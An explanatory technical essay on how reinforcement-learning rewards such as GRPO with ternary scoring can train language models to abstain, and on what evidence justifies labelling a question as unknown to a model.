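# What counts as ground truth for model ignorance in reinforcement learning rewards

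## How a reward can teach a model to say "I don't know"

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, usually by saying something like "I don't know". Researchers study abstention mainly as a remedy for hallucination, in which a model makes plausible but false statements. A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates but is useless, so the aim is to have it abstain on the right questions. One way to train this is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own responses and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

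It is difficult to determine which questions a model should answer with "I don't know". A checker can compare other answers with a reference answer, but it has no reference for "I don't know", because whether that response is appropriate depends on the model as well as the question, and the model changes as it trains. Some methods therefore attach an ignorance label to each question the model is taken not to know the answer to, and reward the model for abstaining on those questions. Whether such a label is justified depends a good deal on how the training works.

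### Rollouts, groups and advantages

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from that distribution. The checker compares the final answer in each rollout with an answer key and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This reward is the only information the optimiser gets about whether an answer is correct. The checker may compare numbers or formulas for mathematics, or run tests for code.

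These marks depend on the success probability p, the chance that one attempted answer from a given policy, prompt and sampling setting matches the answer key. Nobody observes p directly, and training gives only a handful of draws from it.

Much current work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

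advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now common. If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

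If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when k of G rollouts are correct, the update for that prompt points from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones and is scaled by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, that factor is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 with a single correct rollout and 0 with none.

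*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes the division, arguing that it biases the optimisation, and calls the result Dr. GRPO. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more prompts. Under a right-or-wrong reward, neither change lets the model learn from the rewards of an all-fail group, meaning a group with no correct rollout, because subtracting the mean has already reduced every advantage to zero. Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, and that penalty can still change the policy. From the solve rates logged for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

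### Why guessing wins under a right-or-wrong reward

Under the simplest reward, a rollout that says "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. An attempt with success probability p has an expected reward of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0 and equally good when p is 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that on tests graded this way, some guess always has a higher expected score than a blank. However unsure the test-taker is, at least one answer on a finite list of candidates has a positive chance of being right. A model with no information about a person's birthday can name any date and expect about 1/365 of a point. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

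Their argument is mainly about evaluation. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, and developers choose between models by such scores. But Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that the same arithmetic applies to the standard training reward. Under GRPO, when a group contains some correct answers and some failures, abstentions and wrong answers both score below the mean, so the update makes them less likely. When a group contains no correct answers, both have an advantage of zero, so no group ever raises the probability of abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this effect when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Abstention soon fell to zero, and the trained model answered 44% of the test questions incorrectly and abstained on none.

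Telling a finished model the penalty for a wrong answer can make it abstain more often, but a good deal of the improvement must still come from training. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and found that they did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four ended with negative scores, so a model that abstained on every question would have beaten them.

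### Putting a price on errors

The obvious repair is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. A ternary reward does this with three values: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The expected reward of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

and abstaining always yields 0. Answering is the better choice when the first quantity is above zero, that is, when

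p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call it Chow's threshold and trace it to a 1970 paper by Chow. With λ = 1, the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, and the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Suppose the policy succeeds on a question 70% of the time. At λ = 1, the expected reward for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the policy should answer. At λ = 4.5, it is 0.7 − 1.35 = −0.65, so the policy should abstain, although it is right more often than not. Setting λ to 0 restores the original reward and makes the threshold zero.

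To get answers only above a threshold t, a designer can set λ = t/(1 − t), which gives 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) Scoring errors as 0 and rewarding abstentions with t produces the same threshold, because the two reward scales differ only by a shift and a positive scaling factor. GRPO's advantage is identical for both, since it subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.

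This procedure doesn't require anyone to measure p, because it compares each response's reward with the mean reward of its group. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when that mean is negative. The table shows this for groups of eight with λ = 1, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Group of eight | Mean reward | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
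| 4 correct, 2 abstain, 2 wrong | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 correct, 2 abstain, 4 wrong | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0 correct, 2 abstain, 6 wrong | −0.75 | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 correct, 0 abstain, 8 wrong | −1 | – | – | 0 |

In the first group, two thirds of the attempted answers are correct, which is above the threshold of one half, so the update discourages abstention. Only one third are correct in the second group, so the update encourages it. Raising λ to 4.5 lowers the first group's mean reward to −0.625, and the update then encourages abstention there too.

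In the second-to-last row, an all-fail group contains some abstentions. Training then reinforces abstention whatever the value of λ, and whether the true success probability is zero or the policy was merely unlucky. These two cases look the same within a single group. Over many groups, the lucky draws should balance the unlucky ones, but in practice they don't always, and a policy can collapse into constant abstention. In the bottom row, no rollout abstains, so all the rewards are equal again and the policy learns nothing about abstaining, however large the penalty. This is one reason to put explicit permission to say "I don't know" into the training prompts, as Mohamadi and colleagues do.

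### Rewards with and without an ignorance label

The ternary reward penalizes errors, and the size of the penalty determines the threshold for answering. It is computed only from the response and the answer key, so nobody has to label the question as known or unknown. Other rewards that need no such label vary the reward for abstaining instead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tunes the reward for "I don't know" and reports that moderate values reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

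A label-based reward first requires a procedure that sorts questions into known and unknown. Abstaining then earns a bonus on an unknown question, and nothing or a penalty on a known one. This trains the policy directly on when to abstain, without taking away reward for trying questions within its reach. But the method depends on the labels being correct. Labeling a known question unknown rewards the policy for withholding an answer it could have given, and the opposite mistake can penalize an honest "I don't know". Someone also has to decide how often a model must succeed on a question before it counts as known, and a label-based method may never express that decision as a number like λ.

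The two precursors of this second kind date from 2024, and both fixed their labels before training began. R-Tuning, by Zhang and colleagues, uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning. According to Gao and colleagues, it probes a model for consistency, replaces the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know", and trains the model on the edited data. RLKF, by Xu and colleagues, also starts from the consistency of answers sampled in advance, but uses it to set preferences among answers, abstentions and errors, and trains the model to favour the preferred response in each pair.

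Gao and colleagues ran R-Tuning and RLKF as baselines for their own method, so the comparison is not neutral. Both reduced wrong answers on NaturalQuestions, but they also reduced correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a prompt alone answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly. R-Tuning lowered these figures to 24.8% and 18.4%, and RLKF lowered them to 28.7% and 40.6%. The learned caution also transferred poorly to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. The prompted model scored 81.7% on it, but the R-Tuning version abstained on 87.8% of the questions, so it had not learned from its training labels to abstain only when it didn't know the answer.

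Offline labels can also go out of date, because they describe the model as it was before training. If training makes a fact easier for the model to produce, the reward may still favor an abstention that is no longer needed. Recent methods therefore often compute the label during training, from the rollouts that the policy has just produced. KARL treats a question as known if any rollout in the group is correct and as unknown if none is. This adds almost no computation, since GRPO samples the group anyway, and the label can follow the policy as it changes. KARL also uses the all-fail group, which gave no signal under the right-or-wrong reward, as evidence for rewarding abstention.

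Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem, and then re-examined 218 problems that an earlier selection rule would have dropped because they earned no reward during training. When they sampled 128 responses to each, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once, so many of the earlier failures were not simply due to an inability to solve the problem. Even after 128 failed attempts at each of the other 102, the model may lack the knowledge, the sampling may have missed a solution within its reach, or the problem or its answer key may be faulty.

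## What it means for a model not to know something

When a model has failed a question 128 times, saying that it doesn't know the answer can mean several things. The information may be absent from its parameters, or present but not recalled when the question is asked. The model may be unable to produce the answer but able to pick it from a list. Some questions also require the model to work out the answer rather than retrieve it. A reward that treats all of these as ignorance will encourage abstention in cases that need quite different remedies.

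### Storing, producing, recognising and deriving

A model stores a fact if its parameters contain the information in a form that some input, or some measurement of the model's internal activations, can reveal. Nobody can read a fact directly from the parameters, so every claim about storage is an inference from a test, and a poor test may miss a fact that the model stores. In an encoding failure, no test reveals the fact. In a recall failure, some test does, but the model still doesn't give the answer when asked an ordinary question.

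A model can produce a fact if it gives the right answer when asked, and the success probability p measures how reliably it does so. It recognises a fact if it ranks the right answer above wrong ones when given the candidates. It can derive a fact if it reaches the answer step by step from other information that it stores or that the question contains.

Early studies mostly tested whether a model could produce the right answer. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) still defines mastery of a piece of knowledge as correctly filling the gap in a sentence, such as one about who was president of the United States in 2024. This test is easy to run, but a model can pass it by guessing. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday at random, at least one of eight guesses is right about 2% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 about 94% of the time. A rule that counts a question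 as known after one correct answer will therefore, with enough samples, wrongly count the birthday as known.

Recognition tests also give credit for guessing. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training corpus is public, so they could check what the models had seen. They wrote questions about events after the models' release and kept only those that three sizes of the model each got wrong in all 11 open-ended attempts. When these questions came with a list of options, the models chose correctly on 33–44% of them, even though they could not have remembered the events. The models also couldn't reliably tell when they were guessing. When they judged their own answers, they were 83% accurate on material from training but 49% accurate on unseen material, which is no better than chance.

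The opposite case is a model that correctly completes a sentence from Wikipedia but can't answer a question about the same fact. The article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a benchmark. One task gives a model the article up to the word "bassist" and lets it continue. Another asks which band Paterson formed with the three. A model may complete the article with Paterson's name and still be unable to name the band. It would be odd to say that the model lacks this information, but a user who asks the question gets no benefit from it.

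A solver who has every premise but doesn't find the proof is harder to classify. The definitions and axioms imply the theorem but don't include it, so looking for a stored answer doesn't help. The solver lacks a proof, and more attempts may find one, as they often did when Chakma and colleagues went back to their unsolved problems.

| Case | Stores the answer | Produces it when asked | Recognises it | Derives it |
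|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesser | No | Now and then | At chance | No |
| Completes the sentence, fails the question | Yes | No | Often | No need |
| Has every premise, finds no proof | Only the premises | No | Perhaps, if shown a proof | Not in the attempts so far |

### What philosophical definitions add

Philosophers have long argued about whether a lucky guess counts as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) restates five of their definitions of knowledge for language models.

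Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, and a lucky guess doesn't qualify because a guess is not a belief. To believe a statement, a model would need high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. Because beliefs belong to coherent systems, the model would also have to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. Nozick requires a justification, which a guess lacks. For a model, that might be a sound chain of reasoning or a traceable source in its training data. Zagzebski requires the believer to reach the truth by aiming at it, not by accident. Austin's more practical definition counts a belief as known if it is true and supports correct and relevant predictions. Williamson takes knowledge to be basic and beyond analysis. Applied crudely to models, his view would mean that a model knows whatever it asserts, which would be useless for training.

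These definitions lead to different conclusions even about simple facts. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals don't. Because these answers contradict each other, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals by Sartwell's standard. It does know by Nozick's standard, because it could explain the classification step by step, and by Austin's, because its mistaken rule about eggs holds for nearly all mammals.

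In this strict form, Sartwell's definition also implies that a solver who has every premise but lacks one theorem doesn't know the axioms, because believing them would require believing all their consequences. By that standard, no mathematician knows the axioms either. Austin's version requires only that the model probably know the relevant consequences. This is closer to how people talk, but someone has to decide which consequences are relevant.

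Fierro and colleagues surveyed philosophers and computer scientists and found no agreement on whether language models know things. Of the philosophers, 54% said language models do not know things at present and 11% said they do. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Zagzebski's definition of knowledge was the most popular overall, but it is among the hardest to test because it depends on why a model reached its answer.

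Other researchers treat a model's knowledge as something that explains its behavior. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adapts the philosopher Davies's account of tacit knowledge, in which knowledge is an internal structure that causally explains what a system does. This is close to defining knowledge as stored information. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, uses only outputs to test whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts how a model responds to new prompts. The predictions are better for more capable models. This is some evidence that talk of belief is more than a figure of speech, but it doesn't establish how many failed answers should count as ignorance.

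### Ranking answers that the model never gives

A definition that a computer can apply comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They start with a question, a set of plausible answers and some method of scoring each answer. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every wrong one, which counts as perfect knowledge under this definition. The definition averages K over all phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one.

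K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the words or pieces of words it outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model marks the answer as correct when a prompt presents it. Internal methods can use the network's activations. Here they trained a probe, a linear classifier that estimates from the activations whether an answer is correct. If the internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

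They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about whom a person had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician or who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute. Each model answered every question once by choosing the most likely token at each step, then 1,000 more times by sampling. Another language model compared these responses with the reference answer.

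One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer put the correct answer first in only three pairs, because "BMW" had a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Asking the model to grade each answer got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

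The probe gave a higher K than any external method for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the list of candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. Under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 0.01, the figure was 7.2% of all questions. If the ranking reflects knowledge, 1,000 wrong samples don't show that the model lacks the fact.

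### Luck and appearance in the rankings

The true answer was in those lists only because someone added it, and it could have come first for reasons other than the model's knowledge, the simplest of which is luck. If scores are unrelated to truth, the added answer comes first in one list out of n + 1, where n is the number of wrong candidates. According to an appendix, the questions about marriage had about 315,000 candidate answers across the three models, or more than 200 per question. Luck would put the true answer first in fewer than one in 200 lists of that length, far short of one in six. But some lists were much shorter. The one for the Volvo B58 had six entries, so a random order would put any given entry first one time in six. Luck therefore accounts for some of the 9%, but how much depends on how many lists were that short.

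A more serious worry is that the probe may respond to how an answer looks. The correct answers in its training data all matched the dataset's reference answers exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes outputs more varied and often less tidy. The probe could have learned, in part, to tell a neat database name from a looser one, and the answers that the researchers added by hand were neat names from the same database. Appearance can't be the whole explanation, since a favourite wrong answer like "BMW" looks just as neat. But it could narrow a list of 200 candidates to a handful, which the probe might then rank at random. With five neat wrong answers remaining, the true one would come first one time in six, which is about the observed rate.

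The paper's appendices address related concerns but not this one. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions. They used wrong answers that the model itself had generated, because a probe trained on invented ones might learn only which answers the model is likely to generate. They also trained mostly on questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to compare answers to the same question rather than just spot easy questions. They say they did not check whether these problems would have arisen in their experiment. They do not report testing this concern directly by adding a false but equally neat name from the same database and counting how often the probe ranked it first.

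*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives this worry some support. In ordinary question answering, a simple classifier using ten features of an answer's surface form matched or beat probes when the researchers transferred both to new data. In a controlled test of whether models could verify answers, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" ranked valid answers well, scoring between 0.887 and 0.980, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe raised the score by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. Much of what looked hidden was available at the output, and the models erred because their threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites other reasons for caution, including a finding that a model's internal states look the same whether it recalls something true or false.

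One comparison in *Inside-Out* avoids the problem of the added answer by using only answers that the models sampled. The answer that the probe scored highest was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. This suggests that the internal state carries a little extra information.

The probe can also rank the right answer first while giving it a low score. It gave "Volvo Buses", the right answer, 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate. The experiment is good evidence that models sometimes recognise answers they don't produce, but poor evidence that they know the answers to 9% of the questions and can't say them.

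### Encoding failure and recall failure

Calderon and colleagues look for stored facts without examining the model's internals, which lets them test commercial systems. They treat a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact probably appeared in training. They give the model the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words, and set two tasks. In one, the model continues the sentence, and in the other, it answers a question placed after the same text. The model responds eight times to each task and passes if a majority of the gradable responses are correct. Passing either task is enough. The researchers switch off thinking, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, so that the model can't work the fact out.

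Their standard for knowing a fact is much stricter. Without the passage, the model must answer four questions correctly, again in a majority of eight responses. Two ask for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and two reverse the relation and ask for the earlier one. In each direction, one question is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language.

The benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, four of them multiple-choice. The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from them and wrote the questions. Gemini also used web search to find questions with more than one possible answer. If any question about a fact failed this check, the researchers removed the entire fact. They removed 43 more facts after a final inspection by hand.

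Across 13 models, larger size mainly reduced encoding failures. The share of facts that Gemma 3 failed to encode fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Among the strongest models of late 2025, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, and GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking.

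Gemini 3 Pro missed more facts from obscure Wikipedia pages than from popular ones. It encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Most models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia presented the fact, though reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap between encoding and recall in OLMo 2, where they could confirm that the facts had been in the training data. For rare facts, a probe could separate right from wrong answers with a score of 84%, while the models expressed the facts correctly 54% of the time. The gap narrowed in larger models.

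But part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in either of two tries, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each question, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 75% of the time. For 40–50% of the facts that counted as not known in the larger models, the model could answer both direct questions and failed only on the reversed ones. It would be a mistake to label the model ignorant of such a fact and reward it for abstaining on the direct question.

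The encoding test may also be too easy, because a model with broad knowledge might infer the answer from the passage. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma's 14% success rate suggests that the passages don't make the answers obvious. However, a larger model can infer more from the same clues.

By thinking, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of those they did not encode. The gain can't come only from more varied answers happening to include the right one, because the models also became more consistent. Thinking might let a model derive the answer. Asked where Oasis played their first show, for example, it could reason that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club that hosted new bands. Calderon and colleagues think it more likely that such reasoning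 helps the model find a fact it already stores, since each question depends on a single fact. But they can't rule out derivation, because a model that stores one fact about a band probably stores related ones, and in practice it is hard to tell recalling an answer with effort from working it out.

### Supplying the first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies recall failure using a smaller hint. When people can't quite remember a word, its first sound often brings it back. Similarly, the researchers gave language models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English question sets. They excluded single-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer.

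The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For Llama-3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of 4,628 errors and made 5.5% of the model's correct answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same proportion of them, between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models.

One objection is that the hint carries information. A person who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues raise this objection and report several controls. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered it, and a generic opening phrase made no difference. These controls show that the token has to be the right one, but a hint that helped only by supplying information would produce the same results.

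A better control uses what the model does without the hint. In 43% of the errors by Llama-3.1 8B, a suitable first token was already among the model's likely options, but it chose another. The hint corrected 54% of these errors. It also corrected 40% of the rest, where it is harder to rule out that the hint gave the answer away. The model also reasoned about each question 16 times without a hint. At least one attempt succeeded on 77% of the errors that the hint could correct, compared with 59% of all errors. The two methods overlap more than expected by chance, but the 59% base rate is high, and one success in 16 attempts can be luck.

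The most informative control used pairs of questions whose correct first tokens were not among those the model was likely to produce. The model received each question once with its correct first token as a hint and once with the first token of the other question's answer. Both answers in a pair were of the same type, such as two cities, and the model gave their first tokens similar probabilities. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should be equally confident when continuing from either token. In four models, the correct token led to the more confident continuation on 60–67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

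That is good evidence of recognition, but only in a minority of cases. If a model always favoured the correct start when it stored the answer and chose at random otherwise, a rate of 60–67% would mean it stored the answers to 20–33% of these questions. Recognition also did little to help the models find the answer unaided. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually remained more confident in its own wrong start than in the right one.

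### Which notion an abstention reward should track

KARL counts a question as known if any rollout in the group is correct, so it tests whether the model can produce the answer. A designer could instead try to test whether the model has stored the fact, and reward abstention only when the fact appears to be missing.

The argument for using present ability is that abstaining is meant to protect users from wrong answers, which harm them whatever the model's parameters contain. When asked about the Volvo B58, Gemma had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and just over a 1% chance of being right. With a penalty λ of 1 for a wrong answer, the expected reward for answering is about −0.98, compared with 0 for "I don't know". A label based on the probe's perfect ranking would mark the question as known and discourage the model from saying "I don't know", which is the better response.

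Whether a fact is stored is also an unhelpful label for strong models. By Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the WikiProfile facts, so a storage label would support abstention on only 2%. But without thinking, the model failed at least one of the four questions for more than a quarter of the facts. The test also requires the passage that contains the fact, which most training questions don't include. The alternative is a probe, but its readings may shift once a reward depends on them. A model's present ability to answer can be estimated from rollouts and an answer key.

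The drawback of this definition is that the label depends on whether the model can reason before answering. GPT-5 passed all four questions for 62% of the facts without thinking, and for about 84% when passing with thinking also counted. Rollouts without reasoning would therefore make many of those facts look unknown. The rollouts used to label facts need to allow as much reasoning as the model will have when it answers users.

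The argument for judging ignorance by stored knowledge is that a policy that stores a fact but seldom recalls it could improve with practice. Rewarding abstention on such a question can make the poor recall permanent, because the reward can reinforce a correct answer only if the policy produces one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, eight attempts include at least one success about 15% of the time. If the policy learns to abstain in six of the eight rollouts, the chance falls to about 4%.

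Longer reasoning or further training may fix a recall failure, whereas an encoding failure calls for new training data or an outside source. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that knowledge a model doesn't normally express might surface unexpectedly, which is a safety concern because some of it could be sensitive. If training has taught the model to say "I don't know" about such facts, its developers may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the information.

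These good reasons to find out what a model stores bear mainly on what the trainer should do with a question next, and much less on what the model should tell a user now. The trainer can base the reward for abstaining on what the model can do now, and use signs of storage to decide which questions get more practice or a larger allowance for reasoning. A storage label would hardly work in mathematics. A solver with every premise already stores what the proof needs, so the label would never support abstention, even when the search is hopeless. The chance of finding the proof within the reasoning allowed matters more there, and a handful of failed rollouts gives only a rough estimate of it.

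## What repeated failure shows about the chance of success

A group of failed rollouts is a small sample of the policy's possible outputs, and its size determines how much we can infer about the success probability p. If the attempts are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, so for a single question it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually report pass@k averaged over a set of questions.

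### Estimating pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard estimator of pass@k while testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They drew n samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 4. There are 210 ways to choose four samples, and 70 of them leave out both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 70/210, or 0.67. A more obvious method is to take p as 2/10 and calculate 1 − 0.8^4, which gives 0.59. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. On average, its result is too low.

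An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off. When the number of samples n equals k, the pass@k formula gives 1 if any sample is correct and 0 if none is, so a trainer who estimates pass@8 from eight rollouts can only get 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" gives three example problems. Codex had a 0.9 chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance for one that undoes a simple letter-shuffling cipher. In a group of eight attempts, all would fail about 23% of the time on the second problem and 96% of the time on the third. But 200 attempts at the third would include at least one success 63% of the time.

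### What zero successes rule out

After K failures, high values of p become implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest p that would still produce K failures in a row at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^K equal to α, here 0.05, gives

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/K).

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, calculate this upper bound on the success probability for a method that rewards abstention when none of 16 rollouts is correct. The bound is 31% after 8 failures, 17% after 16, 9% after 32 and 4.6% after 64. For larger numbers of failures K, it is approximately 3/K. The 102 problems that Chakma and colleagues' model failed 128 times could each still have a success probability of up to 2.3%. Even after 8,192 failures, the probability could be as high as 0.037%.

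Whether eight failures are enough depends on the decision they support. The 31% bound is well below an answer threshold of 50%, so an all-fail group of eight is good evidence that the policy should abstain for now. A threshold of 50% requires only five failures, while 20% requires 14, 5% requires 59, and 1% requires 299. Showing that a policy shouldn't answer a question at present therefore takes far less evidence than showing that it has almost no chance of answering correctly.

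The 95% confidence level also applies to only one question at a time. A trainer who labels thousands of questions will meet some that the policy usually answers correctly but happened to fail. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a correction. For M questions with n samples each, a bound of about log(M/α)/n holds for all of them at once. With 1,000 questions and 64 samples each, this is about 15%, roughly three times the bound for a single question.

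### Why a bound is not a diagnosis

The bound excludes high values of p but never low ones. Eight failures are compatible with a p of zero and with a p of 0.05. To say how likely zero is, one has to assume how common such questions were to begin with. Let π be the share of questions with p = 0, and suppose that all the others have the same success probability q. By Bayes' rule, after K failures,

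probability that p = 0 is π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − q)^K).

If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p = 0 for half the questions and p = 0.05 for the other half, a question it has failed eight times has a 60% chance of being in the p = 0 half, up from 50%. After 64 failures, the chance is 96%. These figures depend a good deal on the starting assumptions.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance that p = 0, if half start at 0 and half at 0.05 | If 10% start at 0 and 90% at 0.05 | If half start at 0 and half at 0.005 |
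|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 60% | 14% | 51% |
| 16 | 17% | 69% | 20% | 52% |
| 32 | 9% | 84% | 36% | 54% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 96% | 75% | 58% |

As the last column shows, even 64 failures in a row are weak evidence that the chance of success is zero rather than 0.005, because a model with a 0.005 chance per attempt would fail all 64 about 73% of the time.

Real questions span a range of difficulty rather than falling into two groups. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fits published pass@k curves for mathematics and coding by letting the success probability vary smoothly from question to question. In the fitted distributions, most questions are hard and many have success probabilities close to zero. As k grows, the average chance that all k attempts fail falls as a power of k, much more slowly than it would if every question were equally hard. With parameters in the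 range of these fits (0.35 for the hard end and 5 for the easy end), a question that has failed eight times has an expected success probability of 2.6%, and one that has failed 64 times has 0.5%. A smooth distribution gives no weight to p = 0 exactly, so more failures lower the estimate but never bring it to zero. Levi also adds a ceiling to pass@k to allow for questions the model never solves, but we can't identify those questions from an average curve.

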